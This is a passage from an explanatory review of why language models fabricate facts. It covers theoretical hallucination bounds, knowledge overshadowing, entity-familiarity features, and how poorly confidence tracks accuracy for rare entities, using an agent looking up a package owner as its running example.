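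The bound concerns base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to leave these models with little miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to responses above the threshold, but those responses make up only 80% of the source. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining favors such improvements, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with little miscalibration of this kind.

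OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. As Kalai and Vempala point out, this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their bound, so the evidence is only indirect.

Most people use models that have had further training, and the bound does not mean that those models must fabricate. For example, a model could correctly recall every birthday in its training data and answer "I don't know" to all other birthday questions. If 20% of birthday questions fell outside the data, it would answer the other 80% correctly and make no errors.

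This does not contradict the theorem, because the model is badly miscalibrated. All of its probability is on responses above the threshold. If every response in the source gives a date and none is "I don't know", those responses make up only 80% of the source. Miscalibration is therefore 20%, which cancels the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model trained not to fabricate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. It could still be well calibrated in the everyday sense of being confident only when it is right.

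Miscalibration alone does not prevent errors, however. Another model might answer every unfamiliar birthday question with the same date and complete confidence. Its miscalibration would also be about 20%, but nearly all of those answers would be wrong.

Adding more abstentions to the pretraining text reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose half of the replies to questions about obscure birthdays are "I don't know". A calibrated model abstains on half of those questions and guesses on the rest. That rate reflects what the writers knew, not what the model learned. To fabricate less than this, the model has to abstain specifically when its training data lacks the answer.

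Kalai and colleagues give an example of a system that never fabricates. It answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. A useful model has to cover far more questions, and they argue that common tests encourage models to guess by giving no credit for abstaining.

### When facts repeat or follow patterns

If no fact is a singleton, the minimum error rate is zero. For example, each country's capital appears many times in training data, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

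References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Kalai and Vempala expect most of them to appear several times, because authors list their work on websites and CVs, and publication indexes copy the details. The singleton rate should then be low, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how models represent what they learn, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. The singleton rate therefore accounts only for errors on facts that the training data lacks, and models can make many more errors by forgetting facts that the data contains.

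The assumption that facts are independent and without pattern only partly fits identifiers. The DOI of the *Nature* article begins with 10.1038/s41586-026, and other research papers in *Nature* use the same format, with 024 for 2024 and 025 for 2025, so a model could infer this part from the journal and the year. The next five digits, 10549, don't follow from the title. Even with the pattern known, 100,000 combinations remain, so the theorem's minimum hardly changes.

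Other patterns make answers easier to guess. If a software package usually has the same name as its project, a model can often guess the name of a package it has never seen. Suppose such guesses are right 60% of the time and unseen packages account for 20% of questions. Guessing then leads to errors on about 8% of questions instead of nearly 20%. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes all possible answers are equally likely.

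Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extended the 2023 bound to patterns like these. They were interested in scientific discoveries, which are also true statements that the training data lacks. Under the original assumptions a model has almost no chance of producing one, since it can't tell a true unseen statement from a false one. They therefore added a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true that lies between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. Within this group,

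α/(1 − α) ≤ (expected true guesses / expected false guesses) ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one correct guess for each fabrication. At 90% it makes nine correct guesses for each fabrication, and at 10% it makes one for every nine fabrications.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then proved that, for a well-calibrated model, the singleton rate sets both an upper and a lower bound on correct new guesses. They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with higher singleton rates more often produced the exact targets, which came from test sets newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. The singleton rate thus indicates how much of a model's output will be absent from its training data, and the strength of the patterns determines how much of that new output is true. For package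 names, a strong naming convention would therefore produce many correct guesses and some very believable fabrications.

### Testing singletons and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 bound on models they trained themselves. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year.

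A bigram model invents films by combining parts of different records. After the genre "drama", for example, it can pick the year of any drama it has seen. Miao and Kearns varied how often each record appeared, trained each model on 10,000 records, and had it generate another 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of false records could stay well below the singleton rate without violating the bound.

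Next they increased miscalibration on purpose while keeping the singleton rate fixed. They repeated a small part of the training data, a method they call selective upweighting. This makes the model overconfident about the repeated records, so it generates them more often and has less probability left for new combinations. In some cases, repeating 312 of 5,000 records halved the share of generated records that were false. Repeating all the records had no effect, because their relative frequencies stayed the same.

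Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small neural language models on made-up biographies. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again fabricated less and learned faster. Because the number of training examples was fixed, more repetition also left the models with fewer people to learn about.

In T5-Small, the smallest model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut fabrications by roughly 40%. The effect varied by model type. In two GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design of most current chatbots, the same late repetition increased fabrications, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages helped none of the models.

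The more serious limitation for agents is how Miao and Kearns measured fabrication. The models wrote biographies freely, so their error rate could fall because they wrote more often about people whose biographies had been repeated. When the researchers asked T5-Small for a particular person's details, its error rate dipped slightly after the repetition began and then levelled off, while without the repetition it continued to fall slowly. An agent that needs the owner of librepods can't substitute the owner of a better-known project, so the 40% reduction probably doesn't carry over to its task.

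A smaller experiment from September 2026 found a weaker effect. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained bigram models on statements about a person, a food and a place. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations as true and drew 200 training examples from those. Selective upweighting reduced fabrications only modestly, and increasing it did not always reduce them further. Ramesh and colleagues used far less data than Miao and Kearns and repeated each chosen fact ten times, so the experiment does not refute the larger reductions, but it suggests that the size of the reduction depends heavily on the set-up.

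Ramesh and colleagues also added random noise to the models' counts to protect private training data. Fabrications rose steadily with the amount of noise. Upweighting and noise both move a model's probabilities away from the source, but upweighting concentrates probability on statements in the training data, while noise spreads some of it to combinations that aren't in the data.

### Probability on unseen statements

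Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, made this difference central to the theory. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data contains no errors, every fabrication must be one of these statements, so the fabrication rate can't exceed the innovation rate.

They also proved a near converse. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen statements, and assume as before that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Then, for any δ between K/U and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

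fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

Suppose K is a thousandth of U. Setting δ to 0.01 then gives a 99% chance that fabrications make up at least nine tenths of the innovation rate, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore reduces fabrication only if the model also puts less probability on unseen statements.

The inequality from Das and Srivastava also avoids a weakness of the 2023 bound because it does not depend on the number of training documents. The error term in the 2023 bound grows with that number unless unseen statements are assumed to have equal expected frequencies. In this example, the 2023 bound would become useless after about a thousand documents without that assumption, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate fabrication.

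However, their result is a weak replacement for the singleton rate, because they have to divide the missing mass by K + 1 to express the minimum in terms of it. If there could be a million true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the innovation rate is at least 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The original bound gives a much larger minimum when its stronger assumptions hold.

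Das and Srivastava tested their idea on word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Across models that used sequences of two to seven words, the share of new texts closely tracked the share of fabrications. A text counted as a fabrication if a human or AI judge thought it could not be a review. The judges did not check whether factual statements were true, so the experiment is only weak evidence about invented names and dates.

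## Why a model invents an answer instead of stopping

A chat model can decline to answer when it has stored a fact weakly or not at all, but it often gives a specific wrong answer instead. Research on how models produce answers suggests two causes. Common facts can outweigh a rarer one, and recognizing a name can switch off a model's tendency to decline, even if the model has stored little else about that name.

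### Competition from more common facts

When asked about a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered "Kim Jong Un". Zhang, Li and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). The association between North Korea and Kim is so strong that the model answers as if the word "singer" were missing.

The same thing can happen with references. DeepSeek-V3 attributed the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan. The right answer was Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a different, much better-known paper on scaling laws.

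To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues paired a common set of statements with a rarer set. The two sets share most of their wording but differ in one part and in the answer. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR

R is HR divided by RR. HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer question, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. R includes RR because the common answer can't interfere until the model has learned it. If a model names Kaplan for 30% of questions about the lesser-known paper and for 60% of questions about Kaplan's own, R is 0.5.

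The researchers trained models from scratch on random token sequences, with 2 to 100 common statements for every rarer one. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this ratio:

R = α × log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 does as much harm as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The formula can't hold for every ratio, since it gives negative rates below P_c and grows without limit above it.

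P compares how often two facts are mentioned, whereas the document counts that Kandpal and colleagues used measure each fact separately. A model may replace a fact that has a thousand mentions with a competing one that has a hundred thousand, while a fact with only ten mentions may have no competitor. So if an obscure package has a name similar to a famous one, a model is probably more likely to get it wrong than the package's own count suggests.

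R also rose with the logarithm of relative length, which is the number of tokens in the question divided by the number in the part that distinguishes it. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short. It answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment, when the question described the contents of the box at greater length.

The constants from the random sequences also predicted how often models would make such errors after fine-tuning on made-up facts in ordinary language. The average relative error was 8%, so a predicted rate of 50% would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues could not test the formula on leading commercial models because their training data is secret.

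A model may still contain an overshadowed answer. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that deletes part of the question. If the probabilities of the possible answers hardly change, that part had little effect on the model's output. Zhang and colleagues used a similar test to find words that had little effect, then lowered the probability of answers that were likely even with those words deleted. On one set of questions, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% with no further training, so the model must have already stored many of the answers it had failed to give.

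Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, but this may depend on when in training researchers measure it. Huang, Yan and colleagues tracked models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025). Overshadowing rose to nearly 100%, stayed there for a while and then fell. It began earlier in larger models but also ended sooner.

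Huang and colleagues explain this by the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At first most of the loss comes from the common facts, so the weight updates mainly reduce errors on those. Once the model has learned them, the rarer facts make up more of the remaining loss, and training begins to separate the rare facts from the common ones. These models trained on the same small dataset many times, but in ordinary pretraining a rare fact may appear too seldom for the recovery to happen.

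### Changing how often a model sees a fact

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, describe the competition as a product of two ratios:

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ (frequency of the right association / frequency of the wrong one) × (fit of the question to the right association / fit to the wrong one)

The formula applies when the model has learned both the right and the wrong association. If the wrong one is 50 times as frequent in training, but the question fits the right one ten times as well, the wrong answer is five times as likely.

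In one of their examples, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who was with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Both have links to the label, but Clapton was with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because its training text links the label more strongly to him.

To test the effect of frequency directly, Tong and colleagues made up 100 people in 50 pairs. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They then trained the last four layers of three existing models on text about these people. They varied how often one of the shared facts appeared with one person, and reversed the imbalance for the other person. A "dose" between 0 and 1 set the size of the imbalance.

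They then compared questions containing the fact that favored one person with questions containing the fact that favored the other. The table shows how far the models' preference between the two people shifted, in log-probability per token, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
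| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The preference grew with every increase in dose in all three models. Because the people were fictional and the researchers set the frequencies, fame can't explain the shift. At full dose, the relative probability of the two names changed by a factor of about 1.8 per token in Ministral-3 but only about 1.07 in Llama-3.2. The models chose between two candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would produce the wrong name in a free answer.

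A strong association alone does not cause an error. Tong and colleagues also blanked out one keyword at a time in questions about real scientists. This shifted the model's preference about as much on questions it had answered correctly (0.50) as on those it had answered wrongly (0.45). Keywords conflicted more often in the questions it got wrong, where 19.3% of keyword pairs favored different answers, compared with 13.7% in those it got right.

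Sources in real training text also disagree, which allows a more natural test of unequal exposure. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions that web pages answer differently, such as whether Mother Teresa's birthday was August 26 or August 27, 1910. The pages came from web data that a standard quality filter rejects. Pan and colleagues confirmed every answer in other sources, then put the questions to 32 models that could not look anything up.

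Kimi-K3 did best, giving both accounts of a fact for 52.4% of the questions and only one for another 45.3%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both for about half. Models favored the account with more supporting documents. They were more likely to recall the fact at all when more documents supported the common account, and more likely to recall both accounts when more documents supported the rarer one. These are correlations. A model that gives only one date may also have encoded the other but failed to recall it.

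### Features that recognize names

A model that has stored a fact only weakly would do little harm if it declined to answer. Whether it declines depends partly on an internal signal of familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split these lists into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They gave models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. Some features were active almost only on names that the model knew facts about, and others almost only on names that it didn't. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a feature of the first kind responds to "Michael Jordan" and one of the second kind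 responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the weights so the model could not produce this feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect, but it could still lead to fabrication. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but it made up an answer when they strengthened this feature.

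These features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the model knew the entity. The features were already present in the base model, which suggests that chat training linked an existing signal to declining to answer.

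*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. It continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it declined to answer.

In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball" when asked for his sport. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by changing the features directly. When they switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed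 those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The researchers' account is incomplete. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and they had to make changes much larger than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

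### When the name is familiar but the details are missing

The default works well for a name like Batkin's, which is completely unknown to the model. It can fail when a model recognizes the name but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. Ferrando and colleagues left such cases out of their tests. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

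Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than when the model was asked about Michael Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

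The model also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Batson is less famous than the other researcher, and his name wasn't familiar enough to override the model's default of declining.

The model may have chosen that title because it outweighed the titles of Karpathy's own papers. Karpathy's name is linked to deep learning, and deep learning is linked to that very famous paper. Lindsey and colleagues describe the answer as a reasonable guess from Karpathy's field, but they did not test whether the titles competed in this way.

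The same could happen to an agent looking for the owner of librepods. The model may recognize "librepods" from posts that don't mention its owner, "kavishdevar", and then give the owner of a related, better-known project. It would be more likely to keep to its default of not answering if the project name had never appeared in training.

Models seem to learn names well before they learn the details. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Even in the smallest model, internal activity distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But when each model described 42 famous athletes five times each, the smallest described none of them correctly all five times, and the largest did so for only 19. Many of the wrong answers identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as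 a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

The internal signal is therefore a poor guide to whether a detail is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* illustrates this with two kinds of wrong answer. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, because Chicago often appears near Obama's name. To distinguish the two kinds, the researchers blocked information flowing from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

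In Llama 3 8B, errors like the one about Obama resembled correct recall so closely that standard detection methods told the two apart with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. For errors like the one about Johnston, the range was 0.86 to 0.93. A model trained to decline did so for 82% of the questions that led to guesses about unknown subjects, but for only 33% of those that led to errors from real associations.

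Errors like the one about Obama mostly concern popular subjects, so an obscure project with a recognizable name probably falls between the Johnston and Obama cases, depending on how strongly the model associates that name with related facts.

### Evidence from newer models

Both mechanisms have some support in models from 2026, but there is less evidence from the models' internal workings than from their answers. Evidence for competition comes from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for which Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that describe one of two similar scientists and include a fact that rules out the other. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. This fits the idea that a strong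 association can override what a model knows, although the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka repeated the steering experiments for familiarity on Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar" made it decline 100% of questions about famous athletes, up from 24%. Pushing it towards "familiar" cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Random changes of the same size produced garbled text instead. The experiment used only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes.

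A model can have a familiarity signal and still not use it. The largest models Brzezinka tested from three other families, including Qwen3, also distinguished real names from invented ones internally, but none of them declined once in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B declined more than half the time on real people but only 3% of the time on real cities, so whether it declines depends on the kind of entity as well as on familiarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a wider comparison of how models describe named people, similarly found that some models often declined while others always produced a confident biography.

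Results for the open Apertus models suggest the same difficulty with real but poorly remembered entities. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the best checkpoint abstained on about 88% of questions about fabricated names. False answers about real entities did not become less frequent, and accounted for 54% to 72% of responses, depending on the checkpoint.

In coding, a model may flag a problem with a request and then fabricate an answer anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests that were theoretically impossible or involved plausible but nonexistent entities. Warnings accompanied 29% of the fabrications from the three models that fabricated least, but only 4% of those from the two oldest models. The researchers suggest that models learn to recognize a suspect request before they learn to decline it. However, they compared different models instead of following one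 through training, and the link between warnings and lower fabrication rates was only moderate (a correlation of −0.46, p = 0.06).

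## Whether confidence falls when entities are rare

An agent that doesn't know who owns librepods can still avoid harm if its confidence is low, because its developer can make it search or ask the user whenever confidence drops below a set level. This works only if confidence falls along with accuracy when entities are rare, and in most of the evidence so far, it falls far too little.

### Calibration and discrimination

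A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

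If a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 60 of them are correct, its ECE is 0.2. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that gave every correct answer 30% confidence and every wrong answer 20% would have poor calibration but perfect discrimination. A developer could catch all of its errors by rejecting answers below 25% confidence.

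Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A method that gave every answer 50% confidence had an ECE of 0, because half of the answers were correct, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. Another method based its confidence only on the question's difficulty, so it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

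Xia and colleagues present the second result as a warning, since that method assigns equal confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. The result is more encouraging for an agent deciding when to look something up, because knowing that an entity is rare could be enough if rarity is a good guide to difficulty. However, n-gram counts were only a weak guide.

### Where confidence figures come from

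Researchers measure a model's confidence from token probabilities, from the model's own statements or from agreement between samples. The first measure is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, but any chat model can state its confidence as a percentage or in words. To measure agreement, researchers ask the same question several times with some randomness and check how often the answers match.

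*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players, using six models from 2023 and 2024. Average token probability was 0.765 even for wrong answers. Agreement between samples was much better calibrated than token probability, with an ECE of 0.150 compared with 0.356, but the two were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, classifying 77% correctly. The models' own statements classified only 63% correctly, although the models judged only whether they could answer correctly, which is cruder than giving a percentage.

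### How common entities hide errors on rare ones

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always with 90% confidence. Most of the questions concern common entities:

| Entities | Questions | Confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 90% | 893 | 94% |
| Rare | 50 | 90% | 7 | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly 0 because its slight underconfidence about common entities cancels out its overconfidence of 76 percentage points about rare ones. A developer who relied on the average would expect one error in ten answers, but an agent working only with obscure packages would make almost nine in ten.

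Rescaling confidence can't fix this, because lowering 90% to 14% for the rare entities would also lower it for the common ones. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measure the problem using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It has three parts:

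Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being correct. In the example, the Brier score is 0.09 and the calibration loss is 0. The grouping loss is 0.95 × (0.94 − 0.90)² + 0.05 × (0.14 − 0.90)², or about 0.03. About a third of the Brier score therefore comes from giving common and rare entities the same confidence.

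Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in Mistral-7B when they asked it for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Agreement between the model's sampled answers matched accuracy closely overall, but less closely for people with few links to their Wikipedia pages. Nationality made a bigger difference, with calibration satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

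*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list. Someone still has to choose the groups, and proxies for popularity are too crude to sort obscure entities reliably.

### Product suggestions for popular and rare targets

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested whether models' stated confidence reveals when they make up products. Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saw a user's 30 most recent items, suggested ten more and rated their confidence in the suggestions from 0 to 100. A suggestion was valid if it matched an item in the relevant catalogue of films, local businesses or toys sold on Amazon.

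Between 0.6% and 2.7% of the film suggestions were missing from the catalogue, compared with 49% to 61% of the toy suggestions. Each model's confidence changed little between catalogues. Across all combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence ranged only from 67 to 86, while the share of valid suggestions ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

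Ravikumar then divided the users by the popularity of a target item, a real item from their history that the models had not seen. The results for Amazon toys were:

| Model | Valid, popular targets | Valid, rare targets | ECE, popular targets | ECE, rare targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 52.1% | 28.2% | 0.342 | 0.588 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.238 | 0.349 |

Average confidence hardly changed between popular and rare targets. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, as they were for toys overall, the ECE equals average confidence minus the valid share. On that assumption, Mistral's average confidence was about 86% for popular targets and 87% for rare ones, and Claude's was about 74% and 75%.

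Discarding the least confident suggestions barely helped. Ravikumar set thresholds meant to keep between 80% and 95% of the valid suggestions for the local businesses, toys and films. Across 48 tests, the share of invalid suggestions fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, with a median of 0.02, and it rose in 18 tests.

The popularity figures describe the user's target, not the suggested items, so a user with obscure tastes may still have received some popular suggestions. A toy missing from the catalogue may also exist elsewhere. Another language model was used to determine which suggestions matched, and in a check its results differed from a human's on about 22% of the Amazon items. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so they probably had little effect on the overall rate for toys.

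### Confidence in popular wrong answers

Models can also be confident in a wrong answer because it is famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions and varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. The average probability the models gave the option they chose stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, however popular that option was, but accuracy fell from 45% when they chose an option of low popularity to 3% when they chose a very popular one.

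The 3% figure exaggerates the problem because several versions of the questions deliberately used popular options as wrong answers. In one version, every wrong option was more popular than the correct answer. Popular wrong options also did not reduce accuracy for every model. Llama 3 8B got 44.9% right with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones.

Some stronger models did worse when the wrong options were popular, with accuracy falling from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Abdallah and colleagues also made versions in which the correct choice was "None of the above". The open models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that models favor famous names and that their confidence gives little warning of this, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes with popularity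 in ordinary use.

Ni and colleagues found a related pattern when models wrote their own answers. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the topic. When models named the wrong singer for a song, the token probability of their answer tended to be higher if more Wikipedia articles mentioned both that singer and the song, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66 across models. For the birthplaces of basketball players, the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a city.

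Token probability therefore does vary with frequency, but partly with the frequency of the wrong answer. If an agent attributes librepods to the owner of a famous related project, its confidence may be high because the two names often appear together. These findings are correlations with proxies for popularity, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that popularity causes the overconfidence.

### How post-training changes confident errors

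Further training can make a base model less well calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this by comparing five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as near-certain if its average token probability was at least 95%. Their counts give these error rates:

| Model | Near-certain answers that were wrong, base | Near-certain answers that were wrong, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
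|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Base models usually gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar entities, and their near-certain answers were about as reliable as the probabilities implied. Between a tenth and a quarter of the chat models' near-certain answers were wrong. They made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. On PopQA, these errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

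The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's overall results disagree with its breakdown by question set. For Qwen3-8B, near-certain errors rose 35-fold in the overall results but tenfold in the breakdown. The share of the chat model's near-certain answers that were wrong was 26% in the overall results and about 8% in the breakdown. Chat models were also less accurate than base models in the overall results but more accurate in the breakdown. Near-certain errors still rose at least tenfold for every model in both sets of results.

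The chat format explains only part of the rise. Three chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models when Huang and colleagues gave them plain question-and-answer prompts. The researchers also tested each training stage of Tülu 3, a chat model built from Llama 3.1 8B. The base model made 63 near-certain errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Near-certain correct answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions.

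Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to preference training, which rewards a model for making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The reward has no upper limit, so training can keep raising the model's certainty even when the model lacks the relevant fact. In long training runs on Mistral-7B, limiting the gap in probability between the two answers reduced near-certain errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

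Asking again often failed to expose these errors. With moderately random sampling, the chat version of Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Among near-certain answers, agreement across ten samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B (0.5 is chance). An agent could therefore name the same nonexistent owner in all ten samples.

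### Models can judge which entities are rare

Models have some information about how rare an entity is. They have internal features that distinguish known from unknown names, and they can also judge popularity when prompted. Mozafari and colleagues prompted two OLMo models to rate the popularity of entities from 0 to 1,000, and to pick the more popular of two entities. They turned the comparisons into a ranking and checked it against how often each entity was mentioned in the models' training data.

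The ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.74 with true frequency for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Direct ratings had lower correlations, at 0.61 and 0.75. For the larger model, comparisons tracked training frequency slightly better than Wikipedia page views did. The models therefore probably retain some trace of how often they saw an entity, although clues in the names may also have helped.

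The signal is much weaker among rare entities. When the researchers ranked only the 200 least mentioned entities of each type, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.31. They were still higher than the correlation for page views, and for products they were about 0.5. If software packages resemble other products, a model might be able to roughly distinguish the obscure ones. But it could rank librepods correctly among packages and still be unable to detect whether it had stored the owner's name.

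### Why this information may not reach stated confidence

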